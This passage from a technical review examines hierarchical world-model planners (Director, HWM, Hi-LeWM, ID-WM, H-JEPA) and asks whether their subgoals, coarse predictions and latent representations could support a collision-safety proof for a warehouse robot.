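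The worker can make prediction errors grow faster. When the predicted latent is slightly wrong, the worker may choose a different action in the model than it would in the warehouse. Suppose the worker is deterministic and the world model multiplies differences between latents by at most L_s and differences between actions by at most L_a. If the worker's action changes by at most L_w times the change in the latent, the combined system can multiply an error by up to L_s + L_a·L_w at each step. Retraining the worker alone can therefore change the bound.

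The manager adds sudden jumps because it can pick different codes for two almost identical latents, and those codes can decode to distant goals. No modest stretching factor bounds these jumps, so a verifier would have to follow every code that the manager might pick. A 2-second forecast contains at least 12 choices among 16.8 million codes, which gives over 10^86 sequences in the worst case.

A verifier could leave the manager out of the proof by showing that the worker stays safe whatever goal it receives. The proof would then still hold after any retraining of the manager. But Director's worker would probably be unsafe for some goals. It learns only to match goals, so if a goal lies on the far side of a passing forklift, nothing in its training teaches it to wait. Even if engineers added a collision penalty to the task reward, only the manager would learn from it. The proof therefore has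 to cover the world model, the manager and the worker together, or the worker needs its own safety constraint.

### What a picture of a goal shows

Since goals have the same format as latents, the world model's decoder can turn them into images. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Director's decisions are interpretable, and many of their examples are easy to understand. In the Ant Maze, the goals show a series of coloured walls that lead to the target. In Crafter, a survival game, they show an inventory with more wood and stone. At nightfall, they show a cave or small island where the agent can hide.

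These pictures can help people work out why an agent took a wrong turn. The paper's section on societal impact suggests that decoded goals may help people audit failures afterwards or, if they are watching, intervene, but it acknowledges that Director does not directly address safety. The evidence for interpretability consists of example episodes, not tests of whether people who see a goal can predict what the agent will do next.

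A verifier would need to know which latents count as reaching the goal, and whether the worker will get to one of them without passing through an unsafe state. It can't learn either from a decoded image of the goal. In the warehouse, the image might show the empty far end of the shortcut but not the forklift crossing halfway along, so a supervisor could approve the goal without knowing about the forklift.

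Director's manager often learns to pick the most distant goals that the worker can achieve, but it replaces each goal after eight steps, so the worker may never reach one. Sharma and colleagues add that nothing in the autoencoder restricts goals to states the worker can reach from its current position. A goal steers the worker in some direction, and its picture should not be read as a forecast of where the worker will end up.

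Some safety-relevant information is missing from the image. When Director controls a simulated walking figure, its goal images show a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the goal vector probably also specifies a high forward speed, which a still image can't show. Similarly, a picture of a robot 2 metres from a forklift doesn't show whether the robot has stopped or is about to hit it.

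Other details in the image may have no effect on what the agent does, so an observer has to guess which part matters. In a maze where the agent collects balloons, the worker reached the balloons regardless of the wall textures in its goals. In Pong, the goal was a higher number on the score display, which does not show how the paddle will move.

Hafner and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the goals being single points in latent space. They suggest using distributions, or masks that select the relevant parts of the state. A mask could show that position matters and wall texture doesn't, but it wouldn't show that the worker will reach that position safely.

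Director can also succeed without readable goals. When the manager chose latents directly, without the autoencoder, the decoded goals were uninterpretable, but this version still worked in some environments.

### Goal codes that change during training

The world model, autoencoder, manager and worker train at the same time. A code's meaning can change if the autoencoder assigns the code to a different latent, or if the world model starts to use the same latent for a different situation. The survey *World Models* lists this kind of representation drift as an open challenge.

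Director partly protects the worker by giving it the decoded goal instead of the code. If the autoencoder swaps two codes, the worker still receives the same kind of vector. This doesn't help when the world model changes, nor does it help an engineer who has written a list of forbidden codes.

The exploration bonus depends on the autoencoder continuing to learn. A new place yields a bonus because the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, and the bonus shrinks as the autoencoder improves. Freezing the autoencoder early would keep the codes fixed relative to the latents, but familiar places could keep yielding a bonus. The pressure to use all codes evenly also pushes the autoencoder to reassign some of them when the agent discovers a new area.

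Hafner and colleagues did not measure how far Director's codes drift. The closest evidence comes from HESS, another manager-worker agent, which learns a continuous subgoal space while it trains. In *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) encoded the same batch of Ant Maze states after 150,000 and 200,000 training steps. The later encoder placed some of them in different parts of the space, so counts of how often the agent had visited each part no longer matched where the robot had been in the maze. The paper shows these shifts as arrows on a plot but does not give an average distance.

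HESS already penalizes such changes. For states that the encoder φ represents well, it adds a loss term proportional to ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖, where φ_old is the encoder just before the update. This slows the drift but doesn't limit the total, because each update starts from a new φ_old. A thousand updates that each move a latent by 0.01 in the same direction would move it by 10. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) compared HESS with its own method, HLPS, and found that only HLPS's representations evolved stably throughout training.

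Engineers can stop the drift by freezing every network before they verify the agent. After retraining, they could encode a fixed set of recordings with the old and new networks and count how many codes changed. Director's encoder samples codes from a learned distribution, so they would also need to count how often the old network gives different codes when it encodes the same recording twice.

### What later agents changed

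Later researchers have replaced several parts of Director's design. Sharma and colleagues kept its one-step world model and worker but changed the goals. Their agent, MRS, learns from pairs of latents 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps apart in past experience. It decodes each goal from the current latent and a code, which favours goals the agent can reach within that number of steps. MRS scored 866 on the cheetah task, about twice Director's score, and 2,299 in the medium maze.

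The training pairs show what the agent has reached before, but they don't guarantee that it will reach a new goal. MRS also keeps one unrestricted goal generator like Director's. Its other codes describe a change from the current state, so the same code gives different goals in different places. A list of forbidden codes would therefore make even less sense for MRS than for Director, since whether a code is dangerous depends on where the robot is.

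Other agents include the coarse model that Director lacks. *IQL-TD-MPC* trains a world model for the manager at a higher level of temporal abstraction. Schiewer and colleagues trained a two-level stack of world models on recordings cut into fixed-length chunks. The chunks don't depend on what the worker can do, so the coarse model doesn't have to keep adapting as the worker improves. Their agent did not outperform traditional methods, mainly because its policy exploited errors in the coarse model.

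*S3* (2026) describes a manager that accounts for the uncertainty of coarse dynamics when it selects subgoals. Its subgoals are offsets in the environment's state space. If those states are measured positions and speeds, an offset of 2 metres still means the same thing when the policies change.

Freezing the world model is another way to stop latents from changing while a policy learns. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) freezes HWM's pretrained models and trains only a small network that proposes inputs for the coarse predictor. The average success rate was 19 to 36 percentage points higher than with HWM's own search on three of four simulated tasks, and the same on the fourth. A verifier could study the frozen coarse model once and keep the results while engineers retrain the small network, although that network may steer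 the robot into situations where the model is less accurate.

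## HWM and planning through predicted subgoals

Unlike Director, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (HWM), which appeared in April 2026, has a learned coarse predictor, which predicts many time steps ahead in a single step. HWM uses one search to pick subgoals and another to pick actions, instead of a manager and a worker. A verifier therefore has fewer networks to analyse, but the robot's safety depends on how accurate the coarse predictor is for the particular plans that the search selects.

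### How HWM finds a subgoal

HWM's fine predictor F₁ and coarse predictor F₂ share one encoder and one latent space, so the fine level can use a coarse prediction directly as its target.

To train the coarse predictor, HWM first picks several moments, called waypoints, from a recorded trajectory. An action encoder compresses the actions between one waypoint and the next into one macro-action, and F₂ learns to predict the latent at the next waypoint. For the robot arm, the recordings lasted up to 4 seconds and had three waypoints, the middle one at a random moment. A macro-action of four numbers could therefore represent anything from a fraction of a second of movement to nearly 4 seconds.

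When the robot is running, the planner encodes the current camera image as z₁ and an image of the goal as z_g. It then works from the top down:

1. It searches for macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimize ‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z₁)‖₁, the distance between the goal and the last predicted latent.
2. It takes the first latent predicted along this sequence as the subgoal z̃₁.
3. It searches for primitive actions a₁, …, a_h that minimize ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z₁)‖₁.
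4. The robot executes the first of these actions, and the planner starts again from a new image.

On the arm, both searches used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution, scores each with the predictor, fits a new Gaussian to the best few, and repeats. The coarse search scored 3,000 candidates in each of 15 rounds before every move.

The coarse search scores only the last predicted latent. Its objective does not require the subgoal to be safe, or even reachable by the robot. The fine level does not receive the chosen macro-action's intended duration and plans over its own fixed number of steps.

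This makes coverage between steps harder to establish. If the warehouse robot used a coarse model trained on stretches of up to 4 seconds, it would need a checked separation of 8 metres from a forklift, including the required 1 metre of clearance. But 4 seconds is only the longest duration in the training data. The search can pick a macro-action that no recorded movement would produce and whose duration is unknown.

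### Success rates on a robot arm and in simulation

The HWM paper compares HWM with a flat planner that uses only the fine predictor. Given one image of the finished scene, the planners had to use a real Franka robot arm to pick up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere, or to open and close drawers. In Push-T, a simulated task, the agent had to push a T-shaped block into a target position that a recorded trajectory reached 25, 50 or 75 steps later. In the maze task, the agent had to navigate layouts it had not seen in training.

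| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Drawers | 10 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Push-T, 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, short routes | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, medium routes | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, long routes | 44% | 83% |

The paper does not state how many trials the Push-T and maze percentages are based on. In a separate comparison of model sizes, its flat planner scores 63% on long maze routes, which would halve HWM's advantage there to 20 points.

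The flat planner failed with the cup because it tries to move directly toward the goal image. The arm has to reach for the cup before moving it, which can take the arm further from its final position. When the experimenters supplied an extra image of the arm grasping the object, the flat planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The fine predictor could already forecast the necessary movements, and the planner lacked only a suitable subgoal.

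The 50 cup trials consisted of ten arrangements with five attempts each, and eight arrangements gave the same result all five times. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 55% to 82% is calculated as if all 50 attempts were independent. HWM succeeded in most attempts on seven of the ten arrangements, and counting each arrangement as one case widens the interval to about 35% to 93%. A collision rate estimated from repeated attempts would need the same correction.

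HWM's failures on the arm came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses. The paper suggests that coarse subgoals can lose details that the fine level needs for precise control. Missing a cup by a few centimetres also matters for safety if the cup is next to someone's hand.

Tuning the planner for task success does not necessarily make it more precise. Using more numbers per macro-action made the coarse predictions more accurate and their decoded images sharper, but it also made the subgoals harder for the fine level to reach. Four numbers worked best on the arm, although larger macro-actions gave more accurate predictions. Stride involves a similar conflict, because a shorter stride would reduce the coverage margin but lowered task success. On long maze routes, HWM succeeded 50% of the time with a stride of 6 steps and 75% to 78% with strides of 10 to 14.

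The HWM paper also tried macro-actions with a physical meaning, the net displacement of the gripper. The resulting plans matched expert movements somewhat less closely than plans made with learned macro-actions (cosine similarity of 0.80 against 0.88). The test was offline, so it gives no success rates. The lower similarity may be worth accepting for a safety argument, because a displacement in centimetres keeps its meaning when engineers retrain the model.

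### Plans that are right only at the end

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether HWM's design would also help a much smaller model. They froze LeWorldModel (LeWM), a flat latent planner with 18 million parameters, and added a coarse predictor and an action encoder with another 12.5 million. They called the result Hi-LeWM. For each Push-T distance, they tried several planner settings and reported the best, averaged over three random seeds with 50 episodes each.

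The hierarchy lowered the planner's success rate. At 25 steps, flat LeWM succeeded in 94.0% of episodes and Hi-LeWM in 89.3%. At 50 steps, the rates were 52.7% and 38.7%. At 75 steps, they were 18.0% and 15.3%, a gap smaller than the spread between Hi-LeWM's seeds.

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the predicted subgoals at 50 steps with the latents of states from the recorded trajectory, and success rose to 73.3%. As with the hand-made subgoals for the robot arm, the fine level could do much of the task when given good targets.

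They then measured how far the coarse predictions were from the recorded latents in plans of two coarse steps. The table gives mean squared errors under three conditions.

| | Each step starts from a recorded latent | Rollout with recorded macro-actions | Rollout with searched macro-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| Second prediction | 0.104 | 0.216 | 0.011 |

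In the first condition, the model never uses its own predictions as input, and both errors are small. In the second condition, it predicts the second latent from its own prediction of the first, and the error on the second latent doubles to 0.216 through ordinary compounding. When CEM chooses the macro-actions, the error on the first latent becomes the larger one, rising from 0.081 to 0.347, while the error on the second falls from 0.216 to 0.011.

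CEM minimizes only the distance between the second, final prediction and the goal, so a small error there is expected and does not show that the robot would reach the goal. It found plans whose final prediction nearly matched the goal but whose first prediction, which the fine level receives as its subgoal, was wrong.

A subgoal far from the recorded halfway point is not necessarily bad, because there may be another good route. Caselli and colleagues therefore also decoded the subgoals into images. Many were diffuse, with the block in no clear position, and did not correspond to any state the agent could reach. Images decoded from predictions made with recorded macro-actions were nearly as sharp as those from real latents, so anyone who inspected only these predictions would have concluded that the coarse model was sound.

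The error table does not explain the whole failure. The 38.7% result came from plans with a single coarse step, in which the first prediction is also the last. Two-step plans did slightly worse, at 35.3% with regular replanning. In a one-step plan, CEM could still choose a macro-action whose predicted latent is unrealistically close to the goal, but the table does not measure this.

The policy in Schiewer and colleagues' 2024 agent also exploited errors in its coarse model, but it learned to do so during training. Hi-LeWM finds such errors through search each time it plans, so freezing the networks does not prevent this exploitation.

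### Why error bounds from recorded data can fail

These results are a serious problem for precision, because engineers would normally measure the coarse model's error on recorded data. Suppose its errors in predicting the separation from a forklift are Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The model then overestimates the separation by less than 0.82 metres in 95% of recorded cases.

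Now suppose the planner compares 1,500 macro-actions, the number that Hi-LeWM drew in each round at 50 steps, and chooses the one with the largest predicted separation. For simplicity, assume that all of them would lead to the same separation and that their errors are independent. The planner then chooses the macro-action whose prediction overestimates the separation most, by about 1.7 metres on average. Although the error stays below 0.82 metres in 95% of recorded cases, the chance that it does so for the chosen macro-action is 0.95^1500, which is practically zero.

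A real model makes similar errors on similar macro-actions, which weakens the effect. Later rounds of CEM may strengthen it, because they sample new candidates near the best previous ones. Adding a penalty for predicted collisions would not remove the problem, because the search would then favour macro-actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

Conformal error bounds for control have the same weakness, because a macro-action selected as the best of thousands is not a random draw from the recorded ones. The bound can fail even if the warehouse, forklifts and lighting exactly match those in the calibration data.

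Engineers could try to bound the errors of all 1,500 candidates at once. If each error has at most a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. With Gaussian errors, this takes the same 2-metre margin as the 300 checks in ten minutes did. Plain conformal calibration would need at least 29,999 cases. But the calculation covers only the first round of the search, and only if its candidates resemble the recorded macro-actions. Covering later rounds would take a worst-case bound over the whole region the search can reach.

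Another possibility is to calibrate on the macro-actions the planner chooses. This is awkward for HWM because its action encoder turns actions into macro-actions, but no network turns macro-actions back into actions. A macro-action found by search therefore comes with no list of actions that a robot could execute to test the prediction. According to Xiang and Liu, the released HWM planner has an optional penalty on actions that encode to something other than the chosen macro-action. The penalty is active on two of the four tasks they used, and it encourages a match but does not guarantee one.

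Engineers can still measure the gap between each subgoal and the latent that the robot reaches. If they collect these gaps from independent runs of the complete planner, conformal calibration can bound the gap in similar future runs. The bound would apply only to that planner with that search budget, so doubling the number of candidates to improve performance would invalidate the calibration. The bound would also be on the distance between latents, not on physical distance in metres.

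### Searching near recorded macro-actions

Caselli and colleagues reduced the exploitation by keeping the search close to the training data. They encoded action sequences from the recordings and stored the resulting macro-actions in a bank. Their modified CEM picks a random sequence ξ from the bank and adds a small random change:

candidate = ξ + λε.

The search then adjusts the distribution of ε and leaves the bank unchanged. At least one candidate in each round is an unmodified recorded sequence.

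They tested the constrained search in two ways. With replanning, the coarse level searches again at regular intervals. With staged execution, it searches once at the start, and the fine level then works through the stored list of subgoals. The success rates on Push-T were as follows.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, unconstrained search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
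| Hi-LeWM, constrained, with replanning | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained, staged | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The constraint helped at the longer distances, but the best way to use it varied with distance. Staged execution beat the flat planner by 11.3 points at 50 steps. At 75 steps, replanning was better, probably because staged execution follows a stored list and cannot correct an inaccurate forecast. No version of the hierarchy beat the flat planner at 25 steps. Even the 64.0% is below the 73.3% achieved with recorded subgoals.

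The constraint has further gaps for a safety proof. The random changes are Gaussian, so their size has no upper bound. The search also draws from the bank regardless of the current situation. It can try a macro-action recorded in an empty corridor when a forklift is 2 metres away, even if the training data contain nothing like that combination. A stricter version would compare each pair of latent and macro-action with the recorded pairs and reject it if it is too far from all of them.

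As a simpler safeguard, HWM's own search limits each coordinate of a macro-action to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of 4,096 training macro-actions. This still allows combinations of values that never occurred among them. Similarly, a height of 1.90 metres and a weight of 50 kilograms are each within the normal range for adults, but few people have both.

Caselli and colleagues also tried restricting the macro-actions to a fixed list of 128 codes. In one comparison, this raised success from 20% to 34% at 75 steps but slightly lowered it at 50 steps. They kept the continuous version because the codes made training more complicated. The codes might be better for verification, since they limit a two-step plan to 16,384 possibilities, and a computer can check them all from a given starting latent. Covering every starting latent would still be difficult.

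It is unclear how far the failure extends beyond this model. Caselli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general limitation of hierarchy. HWM's version for Push-T performed much better, but it has 94 million parameters, compared with Hi-LeWM's 30.5 million. Hi-LeWM's macro-actions also have 32 numbers, compared with four on HWM's robot arm, and its unconstrained search lacked HWM's coordinate limits. On a second task, in which a simulated arm moves a cube, the unconstrained hierarchy roughly matched or beat flat LeWM at all three distances. Exploitation of a coarse model can therefore be serious on one task but not on another, so an engineer would have to test for it on each.

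### Subgoals from generators and trained heads

Two follow-ups from October 2026 change how the coarse level arrives at a subgoal. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a planner called ID-WM in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*. They note that a powerful search will find "wormholes" in a learned model, transitions that the model predicts but that could not happen.

ID-WM replaces the coarse predictor with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state and a noise vector, it generates a subgoal, a state that the agent should be able to reach within a fixed time (25 steps in the experiments). The planner searches over noise vectors. If the generator is well trained, ordinary noise always gives a plausible subgoal, whereas an arbitrary macro-action in HWM may not.

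The search can still select unusual noise, so Zhou and colleagues add a penalty when a coordinate is larger than 2 in absolute value. Success rates were consistently higher with the penalty, which suggests that some exploitation remained without it. The penalty still misses some very unusual vectors. In the image-based version, the noise has 256 coordinates and a typical length of about 16. A vector with every coordinate equal to 2 incurs no penalty, even though its length is 32, which random sampling would almost never produce.

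On Push-T from images, ID-WM succeeded in 90%, 60% and 50% of trials at 25, 50 and 75 steps, while HWM succeeded in 96%, 46% and 14%. The HWM scores come from a reimplementation, because the official code for that version was not public. At 50 and 75 steps, they are far below the 78% and 61% reported in the HWM paper. The flat planner also scored much lower than in that paper, so the tests may have been harder. The comparison therefore does not show which design is better.

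The fixed time limit would help a verifier calculate a coverage margin. But the generator learns what the agent can reach in 25 steps only from examples, and the fine level may need longer to reach a subgoal. ID-WM has no proof that every generated subgoal is reachable.

Xiang and Liu replace HWM's coarse search with a small network, called a head, that computes its predictions directly from the current latent and the goal. During training, its predictions must match every intermediate latent in a recorded trajectory as well as the endpoint. This addresses the weakness in Hi-LeWM's two-step plans, where only the last prediction counted.

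The head's gains over HWM's search came on a cube task (from 51.3% to 70.4%), in a set of four rooms (from 72.0% to 100%) and in an ant maze (from 35.3% to 71.1%), with 50 tasks in each. On Push-T, both methods scored 48.7%. (HWM's search and a two-level H-JEPA each beat the other in two of these four environments.)

The gains were smaller when Xiang and Liu trained new models and kept related trajectories out of the test data. The head then scored 92.7% against 88.0% on the cube task, but 26.2% against 28.0% on Push-T. They did not repeat this check in the rooms or the ant maze, where the original gains were largest.

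The head also departs from the recorded macro-actions much further than Hi-LeWM's constraint is meant to allow. In the ant maze, Xiang and Liu fitted a four-dimensional space that captured almost all the predictor inputs produced by real actions. Other inputs from real actions lay an average of 0.39 from this space, while the head's inputs lay 49.9 away. Yet the head's inputs predicted the next recorded latent more accurately, with an average error of 0.119 against 0.188 for inputs from real actions.

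Distance from the recorded inputs is therefore not a reliable measure of prediction error. But when no action sequence produces an input, the coarse predictor's output is a plausible next state rather than a forecast of what a particular movement would cause. Planning at the fine level then has to test whether the robot can reach that state. A proof that the predictor is accurate for real action sequences would not apply to subgoals predicted from such inputs.

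Engineers could avoid much of this departure by making the head output ordinary four-number macro-actions. Xiang and Liu tried this in three of the environments and found broadly similar success rates. The head also makes calibration easier, because it computes one subgoal for each situation instead of selecting the best-looking of thousands. But the fine level still searches over primitive actions, and that search can also exploit errors in its predictor.

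## H-JEPA and the loss of fast-changing detail

HWM's fine and coarse predictors share one latent space, so the coarse level has to forecast everything that the fine level encodes. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each level its own latent space. On some tasks, the coarse levels lost details that change quickly, such as the pose of a walking robot's legs, and planning improved. A safety proof could need some of the lost details.

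### A separate latent space for each level

A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts the latent of a future observation instead of its pixels. H-JEPA stacks up to four JEPAs. Level 1 encodes camera images, and each of its predictions covers five simulator time steps. Each higher level uses its own encoder on every second latent from the level below, so the four levels have strides of 5, 10, 20 and 40 time steps. Each higher level also has an action encoder, which compresses the actions between consecutive latents at that level into a macro-action of four numbers, and a predictor, which forecasts the level's next latent.

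All levels train together. The loss at each level is

‖predicted latent − actual latent‖² + λ · SIGReg.

With the first term alone, the encoder could give every observation the same latent, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The regulariser SIGReg prevents this collapse by projecting a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalising projections whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian, so the latents have to vary in every direction.

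Planning runs from the top down, as in HWM, and each level's first predicted latent becomes the subgoal for the level below. To score a plan, the lower level passes its own forecast through the upper level's encoder and measures the distance to the subgoal in that level's latent space. In most settings, a lower level plans only two of its own steps ahead. The agent replans every 10 simulator steps.

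### Why long strides favour predictable features

The prediction error trains both the encoder and the predictor, so training can reduce it by improving the forecasts or by encoding less of what is hard to forecast. Zhang and colleagues prove that no predictor can have an expected squared error below the variance that remains in the next latent once the full state of the world and the action are known. Any random content in the latent raises this lower bound.

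One of their test environments, FourRoom, shows how the minimum error grows with the stride. The agent is a dot that moves between four rooms. A second dot, the distractor, wanders independently and teleports to a random place about every 35 time steps. For a rough calculation, suppose the teleports come at a constant average rate and the distractor stands still in between. The chance that it doesn't teleport during a stride of s steps is q = e^(−s/35), and the smallest possible squared error in forecasting its position, as a fraction of the position's variance, is 1 − q². This is 25% for a stride of 5, 44% for 10, 68% for 20 and 90% for 40.

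The agent's position stays much easier to predict because it depends mainly on the agent's actions, which the predictor receives. The latent has 192 numbers in this environment, enough to encode both dots. But SIGReg only requires the latent to vary, regardless of what it encodes, so a high level can reduce its loss by encoding the agent and ignoring the distractor.

### What probes recover at each level

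To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained four-level models, froze them and encoded new images at every level. They then trained small two-layer networks, called probes, to recover facts about the scene from each latent. Each probe's score was its squared error divided by the variance of the quantity it was predicting. A score of 0 means perfect recovery, and a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

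In FourRoom, probes trained on 160,000 transitions and tested on 40,000 recovered the agent's position accurately at all four levels, but the distractor's position became harder to recover at higher levels. The ant maze probes were trained on 500,000 transitions and tested on 50,000. They recovered the four-legged robot's position at every level, but the 27 numbers that describe its body, mostly joint angles and velocities, became harder to recover at higher levels. In images decoded from the higher levels, the robot's legs are blurred and the FourRoom distractor fades.

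The loss depends on how much the parts of a scene differ in how fast they change. Zhang and colleagues measured this frequency gap as the ratio of the fastest part's characteristic frequency to the slowest part's. In a typical ant maze episode, the ant's body varied about 8 times faster than its position. The gap was between 3.1 and 12.7 in the ant maze, FourRoom and a humanoid task, and in all three the fast part was harder to recover at level 2 than at level 1. In three manipulation datasets, the gap was only 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 lost little.

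None of the six gaps lies between 1.6 and 3.1, so the results don't show where the loss begins. Zhang and colleagues also point out that frequency is an imperfect guide to what is lost, because a fast but regular movement can be easy to predict. A forklift that repeats the same route might stay in the high-level latent while a slower but more erratic pedestrian disappears from it.

The probe results are only suggestive for a verifier. If one small network can't recover a position, a larger one still might. And a probe with a low average error could still miss one pedestrian in a thousand completely.

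Each higher level of H-JEPA computes its latent from the latent below, so it can't restore information the lower level has lost. Two physical states that share a level-1 latent also share their latents at levels 2, 3 and 4. The fibers, which are the sets of states that share a latent, therefore stay the same or grow from one level to the next.

### What the extra levels add to planning

Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with LeWM, the flat planner that Caselli and colleagues had also extended. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds, with 50 tasks in each environment.

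| Task | Flat LeWM | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 0.7% |

In *WARP-JEPA*, an outside group (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrained H-JEPA with the official settings. On the ant maze, their two-, three- and four-level models succeeded 45%, 59% and 62% of the time. These rates were well above LeWM's 18% but did not show the peak at three levels. When the group replaced the gradient-based search with networks that propose plans, leaving the world models unchanged, success rose to 79%, 81% and 84%. The two-level model then did almost as well as the deeper ones, so much of the apparent benefit of extra levels may have come from making a weak search easier. Fewer levels also mean a shorter top stride, which reduces the margin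 needed to cover the time between predictions.

Unlike a flat planner, H-JEPA splits a long task into shorter ones and measures progress in a more abstract latent space. To isolate the effect of the abstract space, Zhang and colleagues planned with level 1 alone and changed only the space in which they measured the distance to the goal. With the three-level ant maze model, measuring distance at level 3 gave a success rate of 22%, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy. They also used the same data and settings to train a version of HWM, which splits the task but keeps a single latent space. Its success rate was a little over half that of three-level H-JEPA. Most of the gain in this maze therefore came from combining task splitting with the abstract space.

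The abstract distance helped more in FourRoom, where it raised the success rate of level-1 planning with the three-level model from 43% to 71%. It brought no clear benefit on Cube and Push-T, where the upper levels lose little detail.

Maps of the ant maze suggest why discarding detail can help. At level 1, the distance to the goal is nearly constant until the robot gets close, so it gives the search little guidance. At higher levels, the distance falls smoothly along the corridors. If a latent ignores leg pose, two states with the robot in the same place count as close even when its leg positions differ.

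On Push-T, adding a third level made planning much worse. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training clip must fit inside one episode, and deeper models need longer clips, so the three-level model trains on 58% as many clips as LeWM and the four-level model on only 14%. With the four-level model, none of Li and colleagues' planners succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. They attribute this to the model's stride of 40, which they say is too long to represent the contact between the pusher and the block.

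The long stride can't be the only problem during planning, because level 1 of the four-level model succeeded in only 1.3% of tasks without the levels above it, compared with 37% for level 1 of the two-level model. Upper-level losses also train the encoders below, so either the shortage of clips or the long-stride losses may have damaged level 1. Engineers therefore can't assume that adding coarse levels leaves a good fine level intact.

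### When the lost detail is a pedestrian

FourRoom's distractor can't collide with the agent or affect its task, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. In their mathematical analysis, Zhang and colleagues define distractors as things that move unpredictably and independently of the agent's actions, and give "other agents" as an example. A pedestrian in the warehouse fits this definition. They might turn in any direction, so their position 2 seconds ahead is hard to predict, but the robot still must not hit them.

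Suppose the top-level latent records the robot's position and the layout of the shelves but nothing about the pedestrian. The fiber of each latent then includes states with the pedestrian in every possible place, including directly in front of the robot. Under a definition by Lutkus and colleagues (2025), which Mootz and colleagues describe, a latent is safe only if every state on its fiber is safe. If people can walk anywhere in the warehouse, no top-level latent meets this definition. A sound proof at this level would require forbidding all movement. Leaving pedestrians out of the specification would avoid that restriction, but the proof would not protect them. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) measures the problem as the largest drop in true safety among reachable states that share a latent.

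In practice the loss is gradual, so a top-level latent might still record roughly which aisle the pedestrian is in. A verifier could then approve routes through other aisles, but the latent would be too imprecise to verify a route through the same aisle, where the difference between a collision and a safe pass can be less than a metre.

An additional training term can make an encoder keep information that it would discard if trained on prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues needed such a term for DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms in many different rooms. The room stays the same within a recording, so it is perfectly predictable. Without the extra term, the encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the arm, and planning with that model failed completely. They also prove that this can happen with any regulariser that depends only on the overall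 distribution of latents, such as the SIGReg used in the DROID models.

The remedy was an *inverse-dynamics* loss, which trains a network to infer the robot's action from two consecutive latents. The network can't do this unless the latents record how the arm moved. But a pedestrian who walks independently of the robot provides no information about the robot's actions, so this loss doesn't train the encoder to record the pedestrian.

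Engineers could add a loss for hazards, for example by training every level to predict whether a near miss will occur during its stride. The top level might then record how busy an aisle usually is, which changes slowly and helps predict near misses. It still couldn't forecast exactly where an unpredictable pedestrian will be.

### Leaving safety to level 1

A defender of H-JEPA could reply that the lower levels still hold the missing detail. The probes support this, since the distractor's position was easier to recover at lower levels. A top level that only picks a route doesn't need to encode where every pedestrian is, as long as a lower level avoids them.

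As designed, though, H-JEPA's level 1 would make little use of the detail it has, because it scores its forecasts after passing them through level 2's encoder. If that encoder leaves out the pedestrian, a plan that hits the pedestrian and a plan that goes around can get almost the same score, provided both end in the same place. Level 1 would need its own safety term, or a filter that can block its actions.

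A proof would then have to show that level 1's latent distinguishes safe from unsafe clearances, with a known error in metres. It would also have to hold for every subgoal the upper levels might send, because a subgoal could be a spot where someone is standing.

Level 1 must also predict far enough ahead for the robot to stop in time. Suppose its steps last 0.25 seconds in the warehouse, which gives the four levels strides of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. With a horizon of two steps, level 1 predicts only half a second ahead. A robot that drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.5 seconds to stop, so a plan could pass at level 1 when it is already too late to brake.

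A proof could deal with this by requiring enough room to brake after every plan. Suppose a pedestrian approaches at 2 m/s and the robot must keep 1 metre of clearance while it is moving. During the half second before the next replanning, the gap between them can shrink by 1.75 metres. While the robot brakes, it travels another 1.125 metres and the pedestrian walks 3 metres. The separation must therefore be at least 6.9 metres when the robot commits to the plan, plus a margin for error in the measured separation. The robot has to brake whenever it can't confirm this distance.

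This argument uses maximum speeds and the current separation, so it doesn't depend on the coarse predictions. The upper levels affect only how efficiently the robot reaches its destination. Engineers could retrain them without repeating the proof if level 1 stayed frozen.

In a separate ant maze experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze level 1 before training level 2. The best version, which used exploratory data for level 1 and goal-directed routes for level 2, succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the best jointly trained two-level model. Swapping the two kinds of data reduced success to 2%, so a frozen level 1 protects the proof only if engineers have trained it on suitable data.

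### LeCun's guardrail costs

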